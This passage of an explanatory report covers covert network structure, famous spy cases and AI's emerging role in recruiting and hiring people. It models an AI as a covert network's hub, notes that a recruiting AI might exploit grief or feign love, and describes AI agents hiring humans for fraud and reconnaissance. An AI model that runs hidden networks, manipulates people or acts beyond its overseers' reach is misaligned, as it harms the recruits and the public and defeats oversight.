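| Ring | 10 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three contacts each | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Fully linked | 45 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If all members are equally likely to be captured and a captured member exposes every contact, the best structure is a star, in which everyone communicates through one central member. If the probability of exposing each contact falls below one half, a fully linked group is better, because the extra links speed up communication and add less risk.

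The second version makes a person's chance of capture proportional to their number of contacts plus one. The organizer of the star accounts for 10/28 of the risk, or about 36%, and the star's secrecy falls to 0.51. Lindelauf and colleagues found that the best shape under this assumption is a reinforced ring, which has extra links across it, or a wheel, which is a ring with a member in the middle. Such networks also hold up well when the authorities target the best-connected people, according to *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009).

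Both versions count only the direct contacts exposed by the first capture. But exposure can spread further, as when Jeffremov led the Germans to Peper, who led them to Winterink. If every exposed person is arrested and talks, any member of a star leads to the organizer, who leads to everyone else, so the star's score of 0.72 is generous. In a ring, the police would need six rounds of arrests to catch all ten members, which gives those still free more time to escape.

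### Do real networks follow the model?

The criminologists Morselli, Giguère and Petit argued in *The Efficiency/Security Trade-off in Criminal Networks* (2007) that how a network balances efficiency against security depends on how soon it has to act. They compared the September 11 hijackers with a Montreal drug-importing network that police had wiretapped. Traffickers need regular income, so they have to talk often and tend to organize around a busy core. Terrorists preparing one attack can wait, so they can accept slower communication for greater security.

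The argument makes sense, but two networks are too few to establish a general difference between criminals and terrorists. Some terrorist cells also behave more like the traffickers as an attack approaches. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe research finding that the groups behind attacks in Southeast Asia and Madrid became more tightly connected as they prepared and did little to reorganize for secrecy. Changing who talks to whom takes time, and people who feel safe may prefer to spend that time on the attack.

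Criminal networks also differ from one another. *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (Manzi and Calderoni, 2026) simulated drug-trafficking networks under repeated arrests and found that different strategies led to different patterns of survival. It objects to treating all traffickers as simply interested in profit. Terrorist groups vary too. *A Basic Model Explaining Terrorist Group Organizational Structure* (Kilberg, 2012) sorted 254 of them into four structures, ranging from loose markets to bureaucracies. It concluded that these structures were shaped by both efficiency and protection against infiltration, as well as by a group's goals, targets and pace of attacks.

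Researchers' maps of covert networks may also be wrong. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) points out that nobody can survey a covert network directly, so its apparent shape depends partly on how observers collected the data. A wiretap, for example, makes the people who talk most look central. A careful leader who never uses the telephone may look unimportant or be missing from the data.

### Why secret organizations write things down

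Compartmentalization would work best if nobody kept a list of members, but Shapiro gives many examples of terrorist groups that kept detailed records. Members of Italy's Red Brigades said they spent more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks. Al-Qaeda in Iraq had spreadsheets of salary payments to hundreds of fighters. In the 1990s an al-Qaeda commander complained that an explosives expert had failed to hand in receipts for a trip he took with his family.

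Leaders keep written records partly because they can't coordinate a long campaign or pay hundreds of people from memory. They also face the same principal-agent problem as a case officer, since without receipts a leader has trouble telling whether a member bought explosives or kept the money. Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian group, made some members report their travel expenses and never found corruption. Its members may have been honest anyway, or the reports may have deterred them from stealing.

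Members may also disagree with their leaders about violence, and Shapiro (2008) gives three reasons in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*. Groups recruit people who are good at violence, and such people often want more of it than helps the cause. Members in hiding know less than their leaders about how the public is reacting. Isolation can lead a cell to value action for its own sake.

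Shapiro models this with a leader who knows which target would help the cause most and an operative who has to choose one. The leader can send the operative a message, but that makes the government more likely to identify the operative and stop the attack. If the two want different things, the operative has less reason to believe the message and may ignore it. Leaders can punish disobedience, but a terrorist group can't take a member to court, and an angry member may be armed and know enough to betray the others. David Ervine, a former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that its leaders had left some "heinous and counterproductive" attacks unpunished because they needed their members' support.

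Shapiro concluded in 2013 that these problems would keep terrorist groups from becoming more than a tolerable nuisance. Ten months later ISIS, which had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul. His account of the dilemma is still convincing for groups in hiding, but the dilemma matters much less to a group that controls territory and can keep its files in an office.

### What if the hub is software?

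A star is most vulnerable at its center, so a principal would benefit from putting the center out of reach. The Dutch stay-behind organization, which prepared people to work against an occupying army during the Cold War, did this with one of its two groups. That group consisted of individuals who were each in contact with an allied base abroad. Lindelauf considers the star the best choice for them because an occupier would have been about equally likely to catch any of them inside the country. No invasion came, so the arrangement was never tested. The Russian recruiters behind Privet Bot were also beyond the reach of the British police, but they were still people whom somebody could identify or bribe.

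The center of the ten-member star could instead be an AI, with nine human members who don't know each other. The police can't arrest or question the AI, so the member they capture must be one of the nine people. If the capture exposes only that person and the hub, 80% of the network stays hidden. Secrecy rises from 0.72 to 0.80 in the first version of the model and from 0.51 to 0.80 in the second. Information stays at 0.56, so the product is 0.44 in both versions, higher than for any arrangement in the table.

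The larger gain comes after the first arrest. In an ordinary star, a captured operative might describe the organizer's face, car or favorite café, and the police could find the organizer and ask about the other eight. An operative who worked for an AI has no such person to describe. Investigators can't offer the AI a shorter sentence or arrest it at the next meeting, the way the Germans arrested Jeffremov. The operative may not know that the messages came from an AI.

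But the operative's phone still contains the messages, the account they came from, the tasks and some record of payment. The police could also keep replying in the operative's name, as the Germans kept Wenzel's radio on the air. An AI that had never met the operative might find it hard to notice the change.

The operatives may also distrust a hub they can't identify. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) argues that sharing information within a criminal organization can help its members cooperate, although it makes them more vulnerable to the police. A saboteur who knows only the organizer's account name can't threaten to reveal the organizer's identity if the money doesn't arrive, and so may demand payment in advance or refuse the job.

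The nine people are also less separate than they appear in the diagram. If the AI pays two of them from the same account, an investigator who traces one payment may find the other. If it contacts them through the same service, the service's records could connect them. The messages might also share unusual phrases or instructions, but this would be weaker evidence because many unrelated people receive similar text from the same AI models. These shared systems do the job that Rajchmann and Wenzel did for the Red Orchestra and create the same danger.

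An AI hub would also need some record of whom it had hired, what they had done and what it owed them. A human organizer can memorize part of this and refuse to talk, but investigators who obtain the AI's stored records don't need a confession. The staff of the Social Research Center apparently couldn't have named their Russian employers, but OpenAI could describe much of the operation because the operators had written their reports with ChatGPT. Shared systems can expose people who have never met even when no AI is involved, as the CIA learned when Iran and China discovered the websites it used to communicate with sources.

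If one arrest has a probability *q* of leading investigators to the hub's records and exposing everyone, the secrecy of the software star in the model is 0.80 × (1 − *q*). At *q* = 10%, it is 0.72, the same as with a human organizer in the first version of the model. In the second version, where a human organizer attracts more attention, the software keeps its advantage until *q* reaches about 36%. Nobody has good evidence for the value of *q*, which would depend on what the operatives shared and how quickly companies and police in different countries compared their records.

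## How are sources caught and networks broken up?

Investigators can search a network's shared records only once they know whose records to look at. Careful sources are hard to identify because they put documents back after photographing them and usually had permission to access them. The first lead therefore often comes from somebody in the opposing service or somebody who knows the source.

### What gives a source away?

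Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel, defected to the United States in August 1985 and exposed two Americans, according to Time's *Double Agent*, including Edward Lee Howard, the dismissed CIA officer who betrayed Tolkachev. Yurchenko knew Howard only as "Robert", but he had seen cables about a former CIA employee, and the agency identified him. The FBI later identified Robert Hanssen by buying his file from a former Russian officer.

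A defector helps only if someone asks the right questions. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) names three people who had left Soviet intelligence and were in the United States early in the Second World War, but whom federal officials never questioned in depth. The person debriefing a defector may also be spying for the service the defector left. Aldrich Ames, one of the three CIA officers who debriefed the defector Yurchenko, told the KGB everything Yurchenko said.

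The second American, Ronald Pelton, had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In January 1980 he telephoned the Soviet embassy on a line the FBI was tapping, but agents could not identify the voice. Yurchenko's description narrowed the search five years later, and former colleagues recognized Pelton's voice on the tape. The FBI still had little evidence to show a jury until Pelton told two agents what he had sold.

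A security service usually knows which building its opponents work in, which makes embassy telephones worth tapping, and it often knows which people to follow. By the KGB's account, its men were following Janet Chisholm, the wife of a British intelligence officer in Moscow, when they saw her meet a Russian who turned out to be Oleg Penkovsky. This method depends on contact between the source and a known officer, so it was of little use against Hanssen, who refused to meet anyone.

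Unexplained money can give away a source who never meets a handler, but it also casts suspicion on innocent people. In 1988 the CIA investigated an officer in its Soviet division whose spending far exceeded their salary. After a year, it found that the officer's spouse had inherited the money. A search for unexplained money also can't find unpaid spies such as Ana Montes.

Some people report a recruitment approach or turn in a relative, as John Walker's former wife did. For a report to work, they have to know whom to call, and somebody has to take them seriously. A double agent or an FBI sting can catch people who want to spy, but only if they respond.

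Confessions provide evidence that other methods can't, but they can also mislead. In December 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine guard, admitted to a CIA officer that he had been involved with the KGB while serving at the Moscow embassy. Another Marine then claimed that Lonetree had let the KGB into the building. That Marine withdrew his story, but investigators spent months on it before deciding that it could not explain the sources the CIA was losing. Confronting a suspect can also prompt him to flee. Two days after the FBI questioned Howard, he slipped away from its surveillance and left the country.

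### Nine years to catch Aldrich Ames

The fullest public account of the Ames case is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994). Ames had a good excuse for meeting Soviet officials because the CIA had approved his lunches with Sergey Chuvakhin, an arms control specialist at the Soviet embassy who it hoped might become a source. On 13 June 1985 Ames carried between five and seven pounds of secret messages out of headquarters in plastic bags and gave them to Chuvakhin. The messages identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources reporting on the Soviet Union.

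The KGB soon began arresting these people. CIA specialists had expected it to move slowly if it ever recruited someone inside the agency, because sudden arrests would reveal that there was a traitor. Ames later said his handlers regretted the danger to him but thought their political leaders had felt they had little choice. By late 1986, as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations had failed or run into trouble. A counterintelligence chief in the CIA's Soviet division wrote in January 1987 that he knew of no remaining Soviet case that was producing anything worthwhile.

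The CIA had several explanations that did not require a second traitor. One was Howard, but he could have known about fewer than half of the lost operations. The agency also tested whether the KGB was reading its communications and found no sign of it. A senior official reviewed the failures one at a time and found a problem in each that might explain it, though such problems are easy to find in operations that have already failed. The KGB encouraged this view. In June 1988 one of its officers gave the CIA information attributing five of the losses to poor tradecraft, and analysts spent much of the next two years trying to decide whether to believe him.

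Few people were looking for a traitor. In October 1986 the CIA formed a team of four, two of them retired officers, but the team did not draw up a formal list of suspects. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), a team of six FBI agents found that as many as 250 people in one FBI office probably knew about the two sources the bureau had lost. The FBI team checked none of them for sudden wealth or unreported contacts with Soviet officials, and it broke up in September 1987.

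In November 1989 a colleague who knew Ames well told the CIA that Ames seemed to have become rich and that his wife's family was not wealthy. The investigator assigned to the tip found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no sign of a mortgage. He also found three cash transactions totaling about $50,000. In January 1990 the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the inquiry. When he came back, his superiors gave him other leads.

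Ames took a polygraph test in April 1991. His reaction to a question about foreign contacts looked suspicious, but he returned four days later and passed. The examiners had not seen a new background investigation in which colleagues described his spending. In July, a CIA officer in Colombia reported, on very limited information, that Ames's in-laws were prominent and financially stable. The investigators put the inquiry on hold.

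The CIA and FBI had meanwhile started a joint search. They listed 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases and picked out 29 for special attention, including Ames. In June 1992 they finally asked his banks and credit card companies for records. Sandy Grimes, a CIA officer on the team, compared his deposits with a chronology of his work that she was compiling. The first match in her list, printed in The Washington Times (2013), was a lunch with Chuvakhin on 17 May 1985 and a $9,000 deposit the next day. Several other deposits fit the same pattern. Time's *The Ames Spy Hunt* dates her discovery to October 1992, but the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General puts it in August.

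The incriminating records had been available since 1987 or 1988. The Inspector General argues that a joint investigation at that time would probably have made Ames a suspect, since only about 40 CIA employees had known about nearly all the lost cases. The argument is convincing, though it benefits from hindsight. Many loyal officers had access to the cases, and some employees with unexplained money would have inherited it, but very few people could have fit both descriptions. Even fewer would also have deposited cash after lunch with a Soviet diplomat, as Ames did.

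The match was strong circumstantial evidence, but it did not show what Ames had given the KGB. The FBI opened a full investigation in 1993, found a torn note about a secret meeting in his trash, and copied letters to his handlers from his home computer. It arrested him on 21 February 1994 because the CIA was about to send him to a conference in Moscow. Since 1985 he had spent almost $1.4 million, more than four times his take-home pay. Ten of the sources he betrayed had been executed. He pleaded guilty, received a life sentence, and died in prison in January 2026, aged 84 (Associated Press' *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets* (2026)).

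### Venona and the names behind the cover names

The lunches and deposits were incriminating only in combination, and the records stayed on file until somebody compared them. Intercepted messages can also sit on file for years before anyone studies them. In February 1943 US Army codebreakers began studying thousands of Soviet telegrams that the army had been collecting since 1939. The project, later called Venona, continued until 1980.

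Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then added random digits from a pad. Nobody can break a message protected in this way if the digits are truly random and the sender uses them only once. But the Soviets had used some pages twice, probably because of wartime pressure, as Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, explains. Suppose two coded messages, *a* and *b*, have the same random digits *k* added to them. Subtracting one from the other removes those digits:

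(*a* + *k*) − (*b* + *k*) = *a* − *b*

The codebreakers then had to work out two messages from the difference between them, which was still extremely hard. They eventually read parts of more than 2,900 telegrams, often with long gaps.

Even decrypted telegrams usually identified sources only by cover name. The National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019) describes how analysts and the FBI collected everything the messages revealed about each source, such as a job or a relative, and looked for a person who matched. One man had the cover name ANTENNA and later LIBERAL, and his wife's name was Ethel. Analysts found both cover names in 1947, but the FBI did not identify him as Julius Rosenberg until 1950. Other sources were easier to identify. The KGB's cover name for Boris Moros was FROST, which is *moroz* in Russian, and one message gave the real name of Theodore Hall, a young physicist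 working on the atomic bomb.

In the summer of 1949, the messages also led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb. Fuchs confessed to the British in January 1950. His information helped the FBI find his courier, Harry Gold. Gold led the FBI to David Greenglass, who named his brother-in-law, Rosenberg. These confessions mattered because prosecutors could use them openly. Hatch writes that the FBI had to agree never to use the decrypted messages as evidence in court.

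There were obstacles besides secrecy. The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold* describes a 1956 memo in which Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, advised against using the messages in prosecutions. A court might have rejected them as hearsay, and defense lawyers could have asked how the codebreakers had filled the gaps. In the NSA's internal history of the project, Benson and Phillips also warn that a person's name in the messages does not prove for certain that the person was a spy. KGB officers discussed people they merely hoped to recruit and even had a cover name for President Roosevelt.

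Venona identified Judith Coplon, who worked at the Justice Department, as the source called SIMA. The FBI followed her and arrested her in 1949 with a Soviet official, but it could not tell the juries what had first made it suspicious. They convicted her twice, but she went free because the FBI had tapped her telephone illegally and arrested her without a warrant (DocsTeach's *FBI Surveillance Log of Judith Coplon's Activities*). Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and prosecutors never charged him.

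The Soviets found out about the project early. William Weisband, a linguist who worked alongside the codebreakers, was a Soviet source, and the British intelligence officer Kim Philby learned about the project while secretly working for the KGB. The Soviets could improve their procedures, but they could not take back the telegrams the Americans already had.

### The CIA's websites in Iran and China

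About 60 years later, the CIA also made a mistake, with the hundreds of websites it built to communicate with some of its sources. They looked like ordinary sites about subjects such as sport, weather and news. On one Iranian soccer site, a source could type a password into what looked like a search box and open a hidden messaging system.

In September 2022 Reuters published an investigation of the system, based partly on interviews with six Iranians who had spied for the CIA. Former officials said the agency had given each source a separate website so that the discovery of one would not expose the others. But the CIA had bought internet addresses in bulk, and some of the sites' addresses were consecutive. Any visitor could also see that the code behind the soccer site's search box labeled it as a password field.

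Researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital surveillance, started with one of these sites. Using only public material, such as archived web pages, they identified 885 sites that they were highly confident the CIA had used, mostly between 2004 and 2013. The sites were in at least 29 languages. Citizen Lab thought a motivated amateur could have mapped the network. It did not publish the full list because some of the sites might still have put people in danger.

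Iran apparently found the system first. Yahoo News reported in 2018 that a double agent had shown Iranian intelligence one of the sites, and that Iran then used Google to look for others with similar features. In May 2011 Iran announced that it had arrested 30 people for spying for the CIA. Former American officials told Yahoo that Iran had executed some of the sources and imprisoned others, and that the CIA had got some out of the country. Gholamreza Hosseini, one of the Iranians who spoke to Reuters, was arrested at Tehran airport in 2010 and spent almost ten years in prison. He had used the soccer site, but nobody has shown publicly that the site led Iran to him.

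The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that Chinese authorities had killed at least a dozen CIA sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012, and had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 in total. *Foreign Policy* later reported about 30 executions. These numbers come from anonymous former officials, and neither government has confirmed them.

The cause of the losses in China is also disputed. Some American investigators blamed the communication system, while others suspected a traitor, and both could have been right. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer whom Chinese intelligence had approached in 2010, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give China secret information and received 19 years in prison. Prosecutors did not publicly accuse him of causing the deaths. It is unclear whether Iran told China what it had found or China discovered the system on its own.

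John Reidy, a contractor, began warning about problems with the communication system in 2008, before most of the known arrests, and later lost his job. As with Ames, someone noticed the problem years before the agency dealt with it.

### How police trace people recruited online

A saboteur hired on Telegram leaves different evidence than a spy does. A fire or graffiti gives the police a time and place, so they can look for phones and faces that were nearby. In France, a surveillance camera filmed a Russian man sticking pro-Russian posters on the Arc de Triomphe. At Leyton, cameras recorded the men who set the fire.

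A phone is often more useful to police once they have seized it, because encryption protects messages in transit but not from an investigator who can unlock the device at either end. In February 2023 British police arrested members of a Bulgarian spy ring led by Orlin Roussev, who ran it from a guesthouse in Great Yarmouth. His devices held almost 80,000 Telegram messages between him and Jan Marsalek, a fugitive Austrian businessman who was passing on work from Russian intelligence. The messages discussed targets, prices and plans for kidnapping, and were central to the prosecution's case. Roussev was not a disposable recruit, but cheaper operatives keep the same kind of records on their phones because they need instructions and want to get paid.

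Cryptocurrency payments can also lead investigators to a recruit. Most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every transfer, and the recruit usually has to turn the money into cash through a business that may ask for identification. Laken Pavan, the Canadian teenager who carried out reconnaissance in Poland, confessed to the police, so they did not need to trace payments to find him.

Some security services watch the places where recruiters advertise. A spokeswoman for KAPO, Estonia's internal security service, told OCCRP that it monitors Telegram and pays special attention to active users. KAPO had arrested more than a dozen people accused of taking orders from Russia, some of whom had vandalized monuments and the cars of a journalist and the interior minister. By September 2024, courts had convicted nine of them.

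Other investigations take much longer. ICCT describes a Latvian group accused of burning a company's premises in autumn 2023. Police detained three of the four suspects in spring 2025, and the fourth was already in prison for something else. Recruits who travel to another country for one attack are especially hard to catch, because they usually leave immediately afterwards. But Russia uses some agents more than once, and each new job gives the police another chance to connect them to earlier ones. Shields, in *Russia's "Disposable" Agents*, cites research by Bart Schuurman of Leiden University, who found that nearly 40% of the people in his sample took part in more than one operation.

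### Why arrests seldom reach the organizer

Only one of the 151 incidents in ICCT's dataset directly involved officers of the Russian security services, and nine others involved people with ties to them. A recruit often knows only an account name, and the person behind that account may be another middleman. A German security source told OCCRP that these long chains of middlemen make it hard to tell which Russian service is responsible.

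Companies can sometimes supply information that investigators lack. In September 2024, after French authorities arrested its founder, Telegram announced that it would give data to governments that made valid legal requests. The data could reveal the phone number or IP address behind an account, but this helps less if the recruiter registered the number in another name or is working from Russia.

Even correctly identifying a suspect may not lead to an arrest. The British court heard exactly what Marsalek had asked Roussev to do, but Marsalek was in Russia. The person who reportedly trained the Serbian group behind the provocations in Paris also remained at large.

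Investigators do better when the organizer lives within their reach. After the posters appeared on the Arc de Triomphe, French police investigated the association whose head the man had reported to and arrested three people. The police could follow the man to another person, as the Germans did when they traced the Red Orchestra from one meeting to the next.

If the organizer is out of reach, governments can try to reduce the supply of recruits. In September 2025 German authorities began a campaign called "Don't Become a Disposable Agent", warning people about offers of easy money on social media. Ukraine's security service and police had already opened a Telegram chatbot where people could report suspected Russian recruiters. Warnings probably work best on young people who do not realize that an odd job is sabotage. They will do less for someone who knows what the job is and needs the money.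 Their effect is hard to measure because a person who ignores an offer leaves no record. A report to the police may be more useful than a refusal, since it tells investigators about a recruiter who still expects an answer.

### Can AI pick out a spy in a crowd?

Following a trained case officer has traditionally taken several teams, with vehicles and hours of waiting, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. Mulligan expects AI to make this much cheaper. Cameras already record far more than people can watch, and software can search the recordings for faces and unusual patterns. If an officer brushes past someone in the street, a system could identify that person and start watching them too. Small drones could cover every exit of a building. Mulligan also imagines drones about a centimeter across that follow an officer inside, but none are yet reliable enough for a security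 service to depend on.

A service that identified an officer years later could also search old recordings for everyone that officer had passed. The source could do nothing about this, just as the KGB could do nothing about telegrams it had already sent.

Mulligan argues that software's ability to detect spying is limited by the number of innocent acts that resemble it. Many people drop paper cups in the street every day, and one of them might be an officer leaving a message for a source. Suppose people in a city drop 100,000 pieces of litter a day, and software wrongly flags one in 1,000. The police would have to check about 100 false alarms every day, perhaps for months, before finding a real message. If they watch only 50 suspected intelligence officers, they can pick up every cup those officers drop.

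AI surveillance is therefore most powerful once a service knows whom to watch. Mulligan concludes that an officer's cover will matter more, and that more officers will have to work without any visible link to an embassy. Harold Nicholson sold Russia the names of CIA trainees in the 1990s. The damage was manageable then, but Mulligan thinks a similar leak could now be catastrophic because software could follow everyone on the list.

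The same AI tools can help the officer choose a meeting place or a route, but a security service with similar software might predict the choice. Mulligan proposes leaving some of the choice to a person's own odd preferences, which is sensible, although people are often more predictable than they think. None of these methods is much use against a recruiter who stays in Moscow and sends messages, because there is no officer in the street to follow and the police have to start with the recruit.

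### How long do spies last?

The cases below lasted from a few months to more than two decades.

| Operative | Principal | Time active | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Wagner | Less than a year | Police investigation after the Leyton fire |
| William Kampiles | KGB | About six months | His letter to a former CIA colleague |
| Oleg Penkovsky | CIA and British intelligence | About 18 months | KGB surveillance, by its own account |
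| Adolf Tolkachev | CIA | About 7 years | Betrayal by Howard and Ames |
| Aldrich Ames | KGB, then SVR | Almost 9 years | Records of his money and meetings |
| Ana Montes | Cuba | More than 16 years | Clues about an unidentified Cuban spy |
| John Walker | KGB | About 17 years | A call from his former wife |
| Robert Hanssen | GRU, KGB, then SVR | 22 years, with long breaks | The sale of his file |

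The people who lasted longest had jobs that gave them a reason to handle secrets, and their employers were slow to suspect them. Their skill is harder to judge. Ames, for example, was often drunk at work and once let his boss play games on a laptop full of classified files. Close surveillance does not always end a spy's career quickly, since Tolkachev lasted about seven years in Moscow.

These are well-known cases, so they can't show how long a typical spy lasts. They leave out spies who stopped in time or died without arousing suspicion, and saboteurs whose fires the police never solved. The Venona telegrams are a rare record of such people, because the codebreakers found sources whether or not anyone had caught them. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 people in the United States who, according to the messages, had a secret relationship with Soviet intelligence.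 About half are still known only by a cover name.

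## What have AI systems done so far in recruiting and hiring people?

All the spies and saboteurs described so far worked for organizations run by people. There is no documented case of an AI system running a lasting covert network of human operatives. But intelligence services have begun to use AI to look for sources, and people have connected AI agents to websites where the agents can hire workers. In both cases a person still chooses the aim. An AI model that turns to humans for help without being told to would be closer to the misaligned AI that some writers fear, and most of the evidence of such behavior comes from tests.

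### An assistant for the case officer

SCSP published its plan for a "Digital Case Officer" in September 2025, after workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from AI companies. The plan follows the recruitment cycle. To spot candidates, AI would search public, commercial and leaked data for people with access to secrets and rank them by how suitable and motivated they seemed. A human would make the final choice of whom to target.

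To assess a candidate, AI would search the person's online writing for signs of money troubles, political beliefs or resentment toward an employer. Many AI models can't explain their conclusions, so SCSP wants the system to log every message and recommendation with the reason for it. The logs would help reviewers, although the logged reason may differ from what produced the model's choice.

AI would do most of its work in the development stage of recruitment. Using an invented persona, it could chat with a candidate for months and retain every detail. SCSP illustrates this with an AI-written short story in which a system called MARA notices a foreign government researcher who seems to doubt the ethics of national research policy. With an officer's permission, MARA talks to the researcher on a message board for about a week. The officer then takes over and arranges a meeting, posing as a corporate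 recruiter.

AI could also help word the request to spy, but a senior officer would have to approve the recruitment, and a second officer would check it for counterintelligence risks. During handling, AI would give the source security advice, watch for signs of stress and match payments to the source's output, though this can encourage fabrication. A human would have to approve any dangerous task, and a named official would be accountable for whatever the AI did.

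The weakness of these limits is that a senior officer approves a recruitment only at the end, when the AI may already have spent months winning the candidate's trust. An officer who oversees dozens of such conversations can't read them all closely. SCSP recognizes that an AI might exploit a bereavement or pretend to be in love because that seems the quickest way to succeed, and the approval would come too late to prevent this.

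SCSP also argues that an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray their country, which fits poorly with a plan for AI to spend months building trust. Handing the candidate to a human officer solves only part of the problem, because handovers are difficult even between two people. A source who learns that the first friend was a machine may feel betrayed and stop cooperating.

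Mulligan would mostly leave the talking to the officer. Before a meeting, the officer could give an AI model the source's social media posts and past reports, and ask it which topics to avoid, what objections to expect, where to meet and what to wear. He compares this to asking a colleague for advice.

Walk-ins are the exception. Mulligan writes that most are disturbed people, fabricators or dangles, but some become a service's best sources, so officers have to reveal themselves to all of them. He suggests that an AI hold the first conversation, after which ordinary embassy staff could send the unsuitable ones away. This would protect officers, but its value would depend on how many good sources the AI rejected. CIA managers turned Tolkachev away for more than a year, and an AI trained on their decisions might do the same.

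### Will AI help sources lie?

Sources can use the same tools. Mulligan thinks some may already be using AI to invent intelligence, though he doesn't describe a case. A source could give a model the names of colleagues, the structure of the office and his own past reports, and get back new reports that fit them. The model could also prepare him for the questions his case officer usually asks.

In the past, few people had the imagination and discipline to keep up a false story for years, and those who could produce convincing fake documents or photographs usually had an intelligence service's support. With AI, an ordinary official who wants a second income can do both. An AI model would probably have caught Juan Pujol's mistake about wine in Glasgow.

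An intelligence service can compare even a more convincing story with its other information. A model can make an invented weapons program sound plausible, but satellite photographs won't show its factory. The danger is greatest for claims about intentions or private conversations, which the service usually can't check another way.

### What have intelligence services actually done?

Mulligan says his article makes few claims about current operations, and SCSP's plan is also a proposal. The most direct report of real use is Intelligence Online's *Comment l'IA peut aider le renseignement européen à recruter des taupes* (12 October 2026). It reported that several European services were testing an AI tool on a dataset from Bauman University in Moscow, which it calls the school of Russian military intelligence. The tool is meant to help with spotting, by picking out possible recruits inside Russia's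 services. Officers would still have to reach these people and persuade them to cooperate.

The evidence about how America's rivals use AI mostly concerns work other than recruitment. SCSP cites Microsoft's findings that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used language models to write deceptive emails, and that North Korean hackers used them to research think tanks and draft messages to experts. Emails like these usually aim to steal a password or get information, not to recruit the victim as a source. SCSP also infers that China's fake LinkedIn profiles "now likely use" AI-generated pictures and tailored messages. Euronews' *Russia used Claude AI for espionage, disinformation and drone swarms* (September 2026) reported that Russia used an Anthropic model for espionage, which covers much more than recruitment.

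The Social Research Center in Latin America is a clearer example of AI helping to manage unwitting people, though its Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork.

### RentAHuman

In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people for physical tasks. An AI agent can search the workers' profiles, post a task and pay through escrow without a person clicking through the site. More than half a million people registered within about two weeks. According to Semafor, the early jobs included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour, and an AI agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer after noticing that supplies were low.

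For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, a study of the site's first two weeks, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. They found that 99 of them (32.7%) had come through programmatic channels, which are connections built for software, and the rest through the ordinary website.

Use of a programmatic channel doesn't prove that an AI was hiring, because a person can write a simple script that posts listings. An AI agent can also use the ordinary website, so the number of AI employers could be higher or lower than 99. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for other signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". Some listings gave workers an address for sending results that would have pointed to the workers' own computers. A person checking the listings would probably have noticed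 the mistake, but it could have come from a badly written script rather than an AI.

The two researchers sorted the suspicious listings into six classes. Prices are medians for each worker.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photographing a place or telephoning an organization |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening accounts in bulk on other services |
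| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following a page |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |

Some of these tasks would be useful to a covert principal, but their labels can make them sound worse than they were. Seven of the 12 reconnaissance listings were for phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours. Another, more worrying, was for finding and contacting a named person in San Francisco. The study's summary gives a median price of $25 for all six kinds of abuse, but that is the median for nearly all the listings, including harmless ones.

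Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules, such as flagging any listing that moves payment or conversation to another service. The rules flagged 52 listings, and the researchers judged 51 of them to be abuse and one harmless. But the six classes contain only 35 listings, and the researchers don't explain the difference. They wrote the rules after labeling the listings, and confirmed two borderline cases as abuse after the rules had flagged them. The rules would probably do less well on other listings, especially if the people posting them knew the rules.

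RentAHuman was much better at attracting workers than at giving them work. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, since one listing can have hundreds, but workers had filled fewer than 3% of them. Of the 37 listings that requesters had marked as completed, 35 had no places filled. One of the researchers did the task in a listing, following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot, but was never accepted or paid. The researchers suspect that many requesters got work for free this way, but a single test can't establish that, and some requesters may have closed listings they no longer needed.

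Workers also could not reliably tell whether a human or an AI was hiring them, even though the site advertised AI employers. The site labeled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including all 99 that had used programmatic channels.

### What became of the marketplace?

It is hard to judge a marketplace two weeks after a launch that attracted worldwide publicity. For a later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, 980 of them from RentAHuman. More than half were marked as cancelled. Two competing sites were almost empty both then and in August.

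After removing advertisements and similar posts, YeckehZaare had 779 real tasks. The sites labeled the requester as human for 676 of these and as an AI agent or bot for 72, which were posted under 20 names. The labels are too unreliable to measure how many employers were AIs, but they give little evidence that AI agents were hiring large numbers of people.

The listings show how a distant employer checks work it can't see. About 37% asked for a photograph, 27% for a video and 31% for proof of identity. Russia's recruiters on Telegram ask saboteurs for the same things, and in both cases the worker has to disclose a good deal to an employer who reveals almost nothing.

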